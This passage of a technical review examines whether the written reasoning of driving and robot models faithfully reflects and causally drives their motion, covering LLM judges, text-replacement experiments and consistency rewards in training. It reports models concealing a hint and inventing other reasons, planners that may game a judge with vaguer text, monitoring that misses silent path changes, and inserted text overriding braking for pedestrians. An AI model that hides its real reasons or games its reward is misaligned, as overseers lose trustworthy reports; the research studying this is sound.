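Asking the model to explain itself afterwards may not help. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a hint into a model's reasoning, then asked the model why its answer omitted something it would normally include. As the title indicates, models did not disclose the hint, but instead made up another reason or avoided the question.

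Until recently, researchers rarely checked whether judges' explanations were faithful. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that none of the earlier studies it discusses did so. Some of those studies checked whether the explanations were coherent or stable, but a judge can give the same coherent, wrong reason every time.

Asking a second judge whether a rationale is right is not a reliable way to find errors. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges rated the correctness of explanations for why a system had denied a request. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, but their ratings barely distinguished explanations that reflected the real reasons from those that didn't (AUC 0.54 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). At least one judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better (AUC 0.97) when asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the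 request approved. For a driving rationale, "Does the speed fall between 0 and 2 seconds?" is therefore a better question than "Is this reason correct?", and code can check this without a second judge.

### Quotations, locked notes and re-scoring

Code that checks the judge's quotations against its input wouldn't catch the mistake in the bus example, where both quoted speeds were correct. Requiring the judge to quote at least one value for each stage of the plan would make the omission visible.

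Tapwal and colleagues go further with a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes short notes with cited passages for each criterion and can't edit them later. It then scores from the notes alone, and a final step combines the scores into a ranking. They report that this made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to labels. In a driving version, the first call would extract the stated intent and the relevant speeds, and a second call would see only those. This would keep a fluent trace from swaying the second call, but that call couldn't recover anything missing from the notes.

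Requiring the judge to cite evidence may also improve its scores. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a text grader that uses a fixed rubric and ties each score to supporting passages. The grader performed worse when the researchers removed the supporting evidence.

Re-scoring tests whether the cited evidence affected the verdict. Mayumu and colleagues describe the principle, which comes from earlier work on language models: changing the features that an explanation cites should change both the explanation and the prediction. Suppose the text is "Slow down for the cyclist", the speed stays at 8 m/s, and the judge answers "contradicted" and cites the speeds at the start and end. The builder can change the input in three ways:

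| Change | Expected verdict | What another verdict would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all speed evidence | Cannot tell | The judge didn't need the speeds it cited |
| Make the speed fall steadily to 4 m/s | Consistent | The judge isn't reading the speeds properly |
| Remove only the sideways positions | Contradicted | The judge relied on something it didn't cite |

The first change has to remove every form of the evidence, including the waypoints and any plot, because the judge could work out the speed from the spacing between waypoints. The builder should also rerun the unchanged input a few times to see how often the verdict changes by chance. A judge that passes all three tests uses the speeds, but an uncited cue could still affect its closer decisions, so the label test is worth running too. If the judge's verdicts often stay the same after the speeds are removed, its rationales are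 a poor basis for grouping errors, and the analyst should start from the waypoints instead.

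## Experiments that change the reasoning and watch the motion

A judge can find perfect agreement between text and motion in a model whose text has no effect on its motion. Suppose the camera shows a red light. One part of the network uses the image to write "Stop for the red light ahead", and another part uses the same image to plan a stop. The text and the plan agree because they share a cause, and they would still agree if someone cut the connection between the text and the planner.

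OneVL, one of the driving models that Wagner and colleagues tested, plans its motion from internal tokens that aren't text, and a separate decoder then puts those tokens into words. The words can't affect the motion, yet they matched it on 77% of the labels, the highest average among the four driving models in the study. OneVL's text may still accurately describe the internal tokens, but its agreement with the motion isn't evidence that the text influenced the motion.

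An experimenter can test whether the reasoning text affects the motion by replacing the text, keeping the images and everything else fixed, and comparing the two trajectories. If the car still stops when the text reads "accelerate", something other than the text is causing the stop.

### Replacing the text in a simulator

VLADriveBench, the simulator benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, includes both a consistency score and a replacement test. The table gives the consistency scores as the percentage of agreement at more than 20 m, 10 to 20 m, and less than 10 m from the hazard.

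| Scenario | ORION | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian standing or walking in the lane | 99 / 82 / 79 | 100 / 99 / 100 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 100 / 94 / 92 | 94 / 56 / 47 |
| Stopped car in the lane | 100 / 92 / 90 | 96 / 13 / no data |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 98 / 100 / 98 | 99 / 82 / 52 |
| Red light | 87 / 83 / 77 | 73 / 67 / 96 |
| Green light | 90 / 84 / 88 | 80 / 55 / 50 |
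| Stop sign | 91 / 74 / 76 | 91 / 100 / 95 |

ORION never falls below 74%, while Alpamayo 1.5 drops to 13% in one case. ORION scores higher in 12 of the 20 comparable cells, and its unweighted average over those cells is 89%, compared with 77% for Alpamayo 1.5. Someone who saw only these scores would probably trust ORION's text more.

For the replacement test, Nguyen and colleagues used empty roads so that no real hazard could also affect the motion. They replaced Alpamayo's sentence with one of their own and ran the language model over it, so the trajectory decoder received the same internal data as if the model had written that sentence. ORION answers three questions before it plans (what the scene looks like, which objects matter and what to do), so they replaced all three answers.

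Any such procedure could itself change the motion, for example if the new text entered the network slightly differently from the original. As a control, the group removed each model's own text and reinserted it through the same procedure. With the random numbers fixed, Alpamayo's trajectories didn't change, and ORION's changed by less than 2 mm over three seconds. Larger changes in the other tests must therefore come from the new text.

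ORION's motion did respond to new text, but not to its meaning. The group took a text that ORION had written just before braking and inserted it at every step of a normal run. The inserted text shortened the planned distance over the next three seconds by an average of 0.437 m, and the same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 m. The original text recommended keeping speed and following the lane rather than braking. The next table gives average changes over nine random seeds on two routes.

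| Text inserted into ORION | Urban route (m) | Suburban route (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text from a braking moment | −0.426 | −0.310 |
| The same words, shuffled | −0.417 | −0.240 |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.818 | −1.141 |
| Slow down and stop for a pedestrian | +0.187 | +0.090 |
| Slow down and stop for a red light | +0.220 | +0.130 |
| Accelerate | +0.172 | +0.124 |

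Shuffling alone would be weak evidence, because a shuffled text still contains words such as "stationary" and "braking" that a planner could react to. In the other rows, a meaningless repeated word had about twice the effect of the real text on the urban route, and orders to stop made the planned path longer. When ORION drove with the pedestrian text in place throughout, its average speed rose from 6.45 to 8.17 m/s. ORION's high consistency therefore comes from the text and the planner responding separately to the same images.

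Alpamayo 1.5 moved in the direction that the text called for. "Stop for the stationary car in the lane" shortened the planned distance over the next two seconds by 0.391 m, and a sentence about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 0.083 m. These are changes to single plans. When the car drove with the inserted text, they accumulated:

| Text inserted into Alpamayo 1.5 | Distance gained or lost after 2 s (m) | After 4 s (m) | After 5.9 s (m) |
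|---|---|---|---|
| Its own text (control) | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Accelerate | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Stop for a pedestrian | −1.6 | −7.7 | −14.9 |
| Stop for a stationary car | −2.1 | −10.2 | −20.1 |

If the car in the unedited run held a steady speed, a loss of 20.1 m in 5.9 seconds corresponds to constant braking at about 1.2 m/s², an ordinary rate for a planned stop. Braking at that rate would also lose about 2.3 m after two seconds and 9.2 m after four, close to the measured losses. The acceleration text made no clear difference on this route, perhaps because the car was already near its top speed, but it did on the suburban route. Alpamayo 1.5 had failed to finish any of its four trials there, and kept getting stuck while its text described speed bumps and animals that didn't exist. It finished all four trials when the acceleration text was inserted.

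So the model whose text influences its driving has the lower consistency scores. The mistimed braking texts found in the error analysis lower its agreement without weakening that influence.

Inserted text does not always change the car's motion. Nguyen and colleagues also placed real obstacles on the road and inserted text about a clear road at every step. Without this text, the car always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it stopped for a stationary car every time. Four trials per case are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the pattern suggests that the text has more influence when the obstacle takes up little of the image.

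Testing in CARLA probably exaggerates the text's influence on Alpamayo, which learned from real footage. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effect sizes measured for Alpamayo as upper bounds, but expect the effects to have the same direction on real roads. This caveat doesn't apply to ORION, which learned from CARLA images.

### Hiding or garbling the text on real images

Wagner and colleagues reached a different conclusion with real images from KITScenes LongTail. They hid the reasoning from the trajectory decoder of both Alpamayo models, stopped AutoVLA from writing any reasoning, and removed OneVL's internal tokens. They gave each new path a multi-manoeuvre score (MMS) and measured its distance from the expert's path.

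| Model | MMS with reasoning | MMS without | Distance from expert with (m) | Distance without (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 | 3.30 | 2.95 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 | 2.51 | 2.44 |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 | 22.12 | 21.28 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.75 |

Three of the four models planned slightly better without their reasoning, although most of the changes are close to the ordinary variation between runs.

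In a second test, the group raised the sampling temperature for the Alpamayo models' written reasoning until the text became a jumble of word fragments, code and several alphabets. Consistency fell sharply, since a jumble can't match any motion, but the planning score fell much less, and the planned paths were still mostly sensible. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the planned motion depends only weakly on the written reasoning, and that the decoder probably gets its information directly from the images.

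### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested Alpamayo 1.5, but they differ in at least three ways. Nguyen and colleagues used simulated images, replaced the text with an instruction that didn't fit the scene, and measured how far the path moved. Wagner and colleagues used real images, removed or garbled the text, and measured how good the path was.

The counterfactual study by Manalu and colleagues helps to separate these differences, because it applied both removal and replacement to the same models on real images. The group edited each model's own reasoning in five ways:

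- Delete leaves no text at all.
- Filler puts in the same amount of meaningless text.
- Swap uses the decision from another scene.
- Mistake has a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".
- Negate replaces the decision with its denial, for example "there is no need to stop".

They also made a paraphrase that kept the meaning, because a network may react to any change of wording. For an edit $T$, they report

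$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a_{\text{self}})$$

where $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path from the model's own text, $a_T$ is the path after the edit, $a_{\text{para}}$ is the path after the paraphrase, and $D$ is the average distance between two paths. If reversing the decision moves the path by 1.0 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.4 m, the result is 0.6 m. The last column of the table gives the movement when the group blanked the cameras, as a yardstick. The DriveLM set has 799 scenes and PhysicalAI-AV, an NVIDIA dataset of real drives, has 349.

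| Model and dataset | Delete (m) | Filler (m) | Swap (m) | Mistake (m) | Negate (m) | Cameras blanked (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
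| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

The last row accounts for much of the disagreement. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its path no more than a paraphrase did, but giving it a different decision moved the path about half a metre more than a paraphrase. A model's own text usually repeats what the images already show, so deleting it changes little, whereas a text that contradicts the images gives the decoder new information. Removal therefore measures whether the text adds anything useful, and replacement measures whether it can change the motion. Alpamayo 1.5's text can change the motion without adding anything useful.

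Simulation can't be the whole explanation either, because these are real images like those Alpamayo was trained on. It may still account for part of the size of the effects in CARLA. The effect sizes in the two studies aren't directly comparable, because one is forward distance lost and the other is movement in any direction.

The choice of outcome also matters, because a planning score can stay the same while the path changes. If the text moves a path from 3 m left of the expert's to 3 m right of it, the path shifts by 6 m but its distance from the expert's is unchanged. The MMS is even less sensitive for some paths, because any comfortable path that resembles none of the references gets 3.5. Both Alpamayo models have a median score of exactly 3.5, so many of their paths could move a good deal without changing the score. For AutoVLA, deletion moved the path by up to 0.67 m beyond the paraphrase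 effect, but a shift of that size is hard to notice in a planner that is 22 m from the expert on average. Wagner and colleagues could settle the point by measuring the distance between each model's paths with and without its text.

Manalu and colleagues describe the coupling as weak, since even the strongest edit moved Alpamayo 1.5's path only a fifth as much as blanking its cameras did. That comparison is harsh, because a change from "nudge left" to "nudge right" might require a difference of only 2 m at the end of the path, and the endpoint moved by 2.1 m on average beyond the paraphrase effect. It would be better to compare the movement with the amount each edit implies. The measure also ignores direction, so it can't show whether the path moved the right way. It may not have, because Alpamayo 1.5's unedited text had no relation to the side on which its path ended. The text may control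 speed much better than steering, which would fit both this result and the braking results in CARLA.

The two replacement studies found the same pattern in ORION. Reversing the decision in its text affected its motion no more than paraphrasing did, while removing the text or replacing it with meaningless text had a larger effect. AutoVLA is another case where agreement is high but the text's content has little influence. Its stated direction usually matched its path, but, as with ORION, its motion depended more on whether text was present than on the content of that text.

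DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model that writes its reasoning before it acts, shows a similar contrast. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) describes a test on simulated tasks where only the instruction tells the robot which goal to pursue. The researchers corrupted the instruction, then gave the robot the reasoning it had written for the correct one. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the corruption. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes edits to claims in the reasoning, such as whether the gripper was holding an object or whether it should grasp or release. Reversing the stated choice of action changed 18.8% of the robot's short action sequences, fewer than gibberish did (22.2%), and didn't move the gripper in the intended direction.

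Images can show whether the robot is holding something, but not which of several goals its user wants. That difference probably explains the two results. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, corrupting the reasoning also reduced performance mainly in tasks where language alone determined the goal. The CARLA override test fits the same pattern, since the model followed the text despite a pedestrian near the kerb, but not when a car filled the lane.

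### Shared causes other than the image

Inputs other than the camera image can also produce agreement. Most driving models also receive the car's speed, its recent path and a navigation instruction, and these alone can predict a lot of ordinary driving. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025; not the group behind DriveCritic) measured how much in *More Than Meets the Eye?* They built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 real driving samples in which GPT-4.1 wrote reasoning to explain the expert's path, and trained versions of the same model on different parts of the input. The table gives scores out of 100 at three seconds, first for predicting the recorded drive and then for driving in simulation.

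| What the model received and wrote | Prediction | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs, with reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| All inputs, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No images and no reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning, no past path | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Images and reasoning, no speed, past path or navigation | 54.56 | 79.19 |

A model given no images performed as well as the full model. Removing the reasoning didn't reduce performance, but removing the data on the car's state and route reduced it a lot. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product and does not cause the plan.

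The comparison doesn't quite support that conclusion, as Manalu and colleagues point out, because each row is a separately trained model. A model that never learned to write reasoning can learn to plan without it, but we can't infer from this whether the model that does write reasoning uses it. The result shows that reasoning isn't necessary for a good score on this test, which also seems so easy that looking at the road doesn't improve the score.

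Song and colleagues also measured how much attention one of the reasoning models gave to each input while generating the path. In the final layer, 27% went to the data on the car's state and route, 19% to the reasoning and less than 2% to the images. They read this as an almost complete disconnect. But 19% is a substantial share, and in the shallow and middle layers the reasoning received more attention than the car's data did. Attention also can't show whether the reasoning affected the path, because a model can attend to a token without that token changing the result.

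For their most direct evidence, the researchers left the images unchanged but mirrored the car's past path, so that a car that had been moving over from the left appeared to come from the right. The models consistently reversed the direction of their planned manoeuvre. In cases the researchers inspected by hand, the text often still gave reasons for the correct turn while the planned path went the other way. The past path therefore influenced the planned path more than the text did, at least when the two conflicted.

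### Changing the scene instead of the text

Editing the images instead tests whether text and motion respond together when the scene changes. Manalu and colleagues erased the object that each model's text had given as the reason for its motion, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo 1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA. The new text never treated the missing object as present, so the text depends on the images. But the new path didn't always match the new text. The group gives examples of this mismatch but doesn't report how often it occurred.

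Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera image and covered a tenth of it, then compared Alpamayo-R1's output with its output on the original image. The text and the path both changed in 221 of 265 cases, only the path in 38, only the text in 5, and neither in 1. They call the 38 cases silent failures, because anyone monitoring only the text would miss the change in the path.

These counts need a control that the study doesn't report. In 88 of the 100 clips, Alpamayo-R1 wrote different reasoning when only the random seed changed. Many of the 221 "faithful" cases could therefore have changed without any blur, and some of the 38 silent cases could be ordinary variation in the path. Rerunning the clean images with new seeds would show how many changes to expect by chance. This control is as important here as the reinserted text was in VLADriveBench.

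### Does faithful reasoning carry extra information?

Mayumu and colleagues also propose a mathematical test for faithfulness. They write $R$ for the reasoning, $T$ for the trajectory and $X$ for the input, and state that a perfectly faithful model satisfies

$$I(R;T\mid X) \approx 0$$

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the trajectory to someone who already knows the scene. In terms of uncertainty (entropy, $H$), it is

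$$I(R;T\mid X) = H(T\mid X) - H(T\mid R,X)$$

The idea behind the claim is that faithful reasoning follows from the scene, so it should add nothing to what the scene already determines. But this fails when a model samples its reasoning at random and then acts on it. Take a single scene in which a model writes "stop" half the time and "continue" half the time:

| How the motion arises | $I(R;T\mid X)$ in bits |
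|---|---|
| The car always does what the sampled text calls for | 1 |
| The car does so 90% of the time, and the opposite otherwise | 0.53 |
| The car ignores the text and plans from the image | 0 |

In the first row, someone who knows only the scene can't predict the car's motion, but someone who also reads the text can predict it perfectly. This car always acts on its text, yet it fails the proposed test. The car in the last row passes, although its text has no connection to its driving.

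If the model always wrote the same text for the same scene, the value would be 0 in every case, and the test couldn't tell the cars apart. Alpamayo-R1's text does vary across seeds, and Manalu and colleagues found that a changed decision can move the model's path, so some of that variation probably affects the motion and pushes the value above 0. Under the criterion, this influence would count against the model. The criterion is closer to a measure of grounding, meaning whether the text follows from the scene rather than from chance.

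A positive value wouldn't prove that the text affects the car's path either. In a model like OneVL, random variation in the internal tokens could change both the words and the path, so the words would help to predict the path without affecting it. This problem also undermines consistency scores, and only an experiment that replaces the text avoids it.

In support of their framework, Mayumu and colleagues report that the path was 34.5% further from the recorded one (2.28 m compared with 1.69 m) when the text described the scene and the action poorly. This doesn't test the formula, because it relates text quality to path error without holding the scene fixed, and a difficult scene could make both worse. Even then, poor text could be a useful warning sign of a difficult scene.

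### What a judge's score supports when the cause is unknown

A consistency score measures how well the text described the motion in the drives that the judge evaluated. This is useful whatever produced the agreement. If the text and motion usually match, an engineer can search the text for every drive in which a car yielded to a cyclist. But agreement that comes from a shared cause can disappear in new conditions. If fog or a faulty camera affects the text and the planner differently, a score from clear weather no longer shows how well the text describes the motion.

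Identifying a mismatch requires even fewer assumptions. If the text reads "stop" but the car is still moving at 8 m/s after passing the stop line, the text describes that drive incorrectly, regardless of the result of any experiment on causes.

The score can't show that the car braked because of the pedestrian mentioned in its reasoning, or that correcting the text would correct the driving. It also can't rank models by how much their text affects their driving, since it would have wrongly ranked ORION above Alpamayo 1.5.

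A team that can run the driving model can use the same judge to test whether changing the stated reasoning changes the motion. It could take 100 drives in which text and motion agree, rerun each with the opposite decision inserted into the text, and have the judge compare the new motion with both texts without telling it which was inserted. If the new motion matches the original text in 70 drives, the inserted text in 20 and neither in 10, then the manoeuvre changed as the inserted text directed in a fifth of the drives. A second run, with the original text paraphrased but its decision unchanged, would show how often such changes happen anyway.

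The choice of scenes affects what such a result means. A car should ignore a false sentence that would make it drive at a pedestrian, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that a model whose text strongly controls its motion will also act on mistakes in that text. The fairest scenes are ones where either decision would be safe, such as when a car can pass a parked van now or wait behind it.

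## Using the score in training and at run time

When a judge's score is used as a training reward, the planner learns whatever raises the score. This may be easier to do by writing vaguer text than by driving better.

Suppose a planner produces 16 outputs for one scene with a pedestrian ahead. Eight contain "Stop for the pedestrian", and in six of those the car does stop. The other eight contain "Proceed with caution", with all sorts of motion. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method that both NVIDIA and Foutter and colleagues use, compares each output's reward $r_i$ with the group average $\bar r$:

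$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

Training makes outputs with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If the judge passes vague text, as the Gemini prompt from Foutter and colleagues does, the vague outputs all earn 1 and the group average is 0.875. Each vague output then has an $A_i$ of 0.125, while the specific ones average −0.125 because two of them failed. Training therefore pushes the planner towards "proceed with caution", even though its driving hasn't improved. NVIDIA's rule reverses this result because it gives 0 to text it can't parse. The specific outputs then average 0.375, and each vague one has an $A_i$ of −0.375.

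A planner can increase a consistency reward by changing either its stated reasoning or its motion, so one that is about to run a red light can earn the full reward by writing "continue through the junction". Training therefore needs another reward that keeps the reasoning or the motion correct.

### What happened when NVIDIA trained on scores

*Alpamayo-R1* combines three rewards. A large reasoning model grades the text against a reference, a rule checks the text against the motion, and a third reward penalises unsafe or implausible paths. NVIDIA tested the combinations on a small, 0.5-billion-parameter version of the model. In the table, trajectory error is the average distance from the expert's path.

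| Rewards used | Trajectory error (m) | Reasoning score (0–5) | Consistency | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9 |
| Reasoning | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning and consistency | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7 |

The second row is the closest thing to gaming in the driving studies. The reasoning score rose by 45% while consistency and trajectory error both got worse. NVIDIA's explanation is that the model learned to write fluent explanations that didn't carry over into its actions. But consistency could also fall without gaming if the text improved and the motion stayed the same. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the original model overlooks construction barriers, and the trained model writes that it is nudging right to avoid them. A planner that learned to write this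 sentence but still drove straight would score higher on reasoning and lower on consistency. Human grades of the new text would help to distinguish the two explanations, but NVIDIA reports only grades from the critic that supplied the reward.

The third row is more encouraging, because the error fell to 1.92 m even though that run had no reward for staying near the expert's path. Presumably the reasoning reward moved the text towards the right decision, and the consistency reward moved the motion towards the text. If the planner had rewritten its text to fit bad motion, the reasoning score should have dropped, but it stayed at 4.5. In a stop-sign example, the original model wrote that it would stop and then accelerate, but it stopped halfway and never moved off. The trained model stopped and then accelerated.

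The consistency figure of 0.85 is harder for outsiders to check. NVIDIA's paper outlines its rule for matching text to meta-actions but leaves out the parser, the thresholds, and the list of meta-action sequences that count as each decision. Another group could build a similar rule but couldn't reproduce the 0.85. Nguyen and colleagues remark that NVIDIA reports internal measurements of alignment without publishing the method, which is too strong because the paper does give this outline.

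Nguyen and colleagues provide a partial independent check by comparing Alpamayo-R1 with Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator. They describe Alpamayo 1.5 as having received further reinforcement learning specifically to align text and action. Averaged over the 20 combinations of scenario and distance with data for both models, agreement was 78% for Alpamayo-R1 and 77% for Alpamayo 1.5. They therefore didn't find the higher agreement that a consistency reward is supposed to produce, but CARLA is an unfamiliar environment for both models. Inserted text did move Alpamayo 1.5's planned path three to five times as much as Alpamayo-R1's. They credit the reinforcement learning with this, though Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

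Training can also damage abilities that none of its rewards measure. Chembu and colleagues compared each driving model with the general-purpose model that shares its language backbone, and found that fine-tuning for driving lowered scores on questions about cause and effect by 2 to 34 percentage points. They attribute the spread to how each team designed its post-training, but don't single out consistency rewards.

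### Pinocchio, a critic trained to spot broken links

Foutter and colleagues first asked whether reinforcement learning improves a planner's reasoning along with its driving. For 200 samples, an annotator compared the text from Alpamayo checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning, noting whether its substance had changed and whether it fitted the scene. Separately, the researchers recorded which checkpoint's path was closer to the expert's.

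The sideways error improved most reliably where the annotator preferred the new text, but it also improved where both texts were equally ungrounded and where the old text was better. Foutter and colleagues call the coupling "weak and inconclusive". "Inconclusive" is the more important word, because they split the 200 samples into six categories, averaging about 33 each, and a win rate measured on 33 samples has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

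They then built a reward for the reasoning itself. Their critic, Pinocchio, is a small vision-language model that judges each of the five links in the chain from image to scene description, justification, manoeuvre and motion. It learned from 40,000 records in four equal groups:

- recorded drives with reasoning written by Gemini
- the untuned planner's own outputs
- records with one field swapped in from another drive
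- records into which Gemini had inserted a contradiction

Gemini labelled every link, so its reliability affects both the critic and the final scores. As a check, four people labelled 100 of the records. On each of the two links that end in the motion, Gemini matched the majority label on 83 of the 94 records where the annotators' vote was not tied, with kappas of 0.73 and 0.74. Its average kappa with individual annotators was 0.63 on both links, slightly above the 0.60 and 0.59 between annotators. Gemini did worst on whether the image supports the justification, where its average kappa with individual annotators was 0.39, compared with 0.53 between annotators. Unlike the kappas in VLADriveBench, these measure agreement with a judge that reads text and motion together. However, half of the 40,000 records contain planted faults, and naturally occurring contradictions may be harder to spot.

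Pinocchio's balanced accuracy on 250 held-out records, measured against Gemini's judgments rather than people's, was 0.88 and 0.90 for the two motion links and about 0.8 for the two that depend on the image. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on consistent links and its accuracy on inconsistent links.

The reward adds up the logarithms of Pinocchio's probabilities that each link $e$ is consistent:

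$$r_{\text{faith}} = \sum_{e} \log P_e(\text{consistent})$$

Five links that each score 0.9 contribute −0.53 to the reward. Four links at 0.99 and one at 0.05 contribute −3.04, so one broken link outweighs four near-perfect ones. The total reward also subtracts the trajectory error in metres, with equal weight. A drop in one link from 0.99 to 0.05 therefore lowers the reward as much as 3 m of extra error does, which is a large penalty when most of the trained planners have an average error of about 4 m.

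### Five rewards on the same planner

Foutter and colleagues trained the same planner on about 100,000 scenarios with Pinocchio and with four other rewards. One was trajectory error alone, and another was a general model applying the Alpamayo rubric. A third, which they call ADE-Reason, asks how much the planner's text $z$ raises its confidence in its own trajectory $\hat a$, given the observation $o$:

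$$r_{\text{reason}} = \tanh\bigl(10\,[\log p(\hat a \mid o, z) - \log p(\hat a \mid o)]\bigr)$$

The last, ADE-Swap, compares the trajectory's probability under the planner's own text with its average probability under five texts that call for a different manoeuvre. The results below come from about 20,000 scenes in Germany, while the training drives came from the United States. The consistency columns give the percentage of outputs that Gemini judged consistent.

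| Reward | Trajectory error (m) | All links | Manoeuvre and motion | Justification and motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 6.12 | 27.7 | 60.1 | 43.2 |
| Trajectory error | 4.17 | 43.4 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| Alpamayo rubric | 4.28 | 57.5 | 78.3 | 64.8 |
| ADE-Reason | 5.55 | 25.0 | 51.6 | 38.0 |
| ADE-Swap | 4.20 | 43.9 | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4 | 82.5 | 71.1 |

Training with Pinocchio as the reward gave the highest consistency, 18 points above training on trajectory error alone, with about 4% more error. Its lead over the Alpamayo rubric is only 3.9 points, and the rubric did better on whether the scene description fits the image (76.9% against 69.2%). Pinocchio is also less accurate at judging that fit, and training on a critic's score can correct only the errors the critic detects.

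Training on trajectory error alone, with no reward for the text, raised consistency by almost 16 points. The motion probably moved closer to what the text already described.

ADE-Reason left the planner less consistent than it was at the start. The formula may be part of the reason. It adds up log-probabilities over 24 waypoints and multiplies the difference by 10, so a gain of only 0.0125 per waypoint scores 0.995 out of 1. Text that helps a little therefore scores almost as high as text that fully determines the path. Text can also make a motion more probable without describing it, as ORION's response to the repeated word "depicts" showed.

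ADE-Swap is the closest of the five to a test of influence, but it barely improved consistency. It may still have made the text matter more to the motion, because text can influence motion without agreeing with it. Foutter and colleagues didn't test this by replacing the text of any trained planner. The same experiment on Pinocchio's planner would show whether it relies on its text or has only learned to describe its motion better.

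The hazard test gives a little outside evidence. The Pinocchio planner changed its path sensibly in 21 of 66 scenes with an added hazard, compared with 16 for trajectory error alone, 14 for the rubric, and 10 of 65 for Alpamayo 1.5. On the strictest measure, which requires text, motion and hazard to all fit together, the counts were 5, 3, 3 and 3, in the same order. The paper's headline 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo is based on those counts of five scenes and three.

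### Would anyone have noticed gaming?

None of these studies documents a planner that learned to exploit its judge, but none was designed to detect one. Gemini labelled Pinocchio's training data and then graded the planner that Pinocchio had trained. If Gemini consistently misses some kind of error, Pinocchio probably learned to miss it too, the planner may have learned to exploit that, and Gemini would then have scored the result as an improvement. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's errors carry over into the reward. They had people check Gemini's labels before training but not the trained planners' outputs.

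The rise from 59.1% to 71.1% on the link between justification and motion could partly reflect more cautious wording, because Gemini's prompt allows vague text to pass. The score for the manoeuvre link also rose. The planner must choose manoeuvres from a fixed list, which makes vagueness harder but not impossible. For example, "speed adapt" covers both slowing for a bend and speeding up after it, and "set speed tracking" fits almost any approach to a cruising speed.

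NVIDIA's training set-up penalises the model for drifting from its original version, which NVIDIA describes as protection against over-optimising a noisy or biased reward. Foutter and colleagues set that penalty to zero, so only the rewards restrained the planner's wording.

A few easy measurements would settle much of this. The team could count how often the text contains a definite claim, and how often each manoeuvre appears, before and after training. If both stay level while consistency rises, vagueness isn't the explanation. A judge from another model family, kept out of training, could score the same outputs, and people could label a few hundred of them. The clearest sign of gaming would be a widening gap between the reward and these outside scores during training.

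### Choosing a motion at run time

A judge can also improve consistency without any training. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the planner's weights unchanged and uses a judge to choose among its attempts. Because the planner isn't trained on the verdicts, it can't learn to produce whatever the judge rates highly.

Their planner controls a simulated robot arm and writes out each step of a task, such as "pick up the soup". The method, called SEAL, then works in three stages:

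1. The planner generates ten different action sequences for the written step.
2. Ten copies of the simulator play them out, each until the planner is ready to write its next step.
3. GPT-4o compares images from the start of the task and the end of each attempt with the written step, and answers yes or no. The robot carries out the first attempt that gets a yes.

The judge therefore only has to recognise whether the gripper is holding the soup. It never reads a trajectory, which avoids the problem of presenting coordinates to a language model. The table gives success rates for the planner trained on the largest dataset, with 50 trials per task.

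| Test | Without selection (%) | With selection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89 | 97 |
| Reworded instructions | 86 | 95 |
| Objects described differently | 81 | 91 |
| Objects added or replaced | 91 | 98 |
| New background and camera angle | 25 | 45 |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 38 | 53 |

Selection can't help when every attempt is bad. Two of the 13 new combinations succeeded 2% and 0% of the time without selection, and only 4% with it. With the smallest training set, selection made no difference to the success rate on new combinations (18% without, 16% with).

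The judge's mistakes set another limit. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that fulfil the step, $s$ the share of those that the judge approves, and $f$ the share of bad attempts that it wrongly approves. The first approved attempt is good with probability

$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

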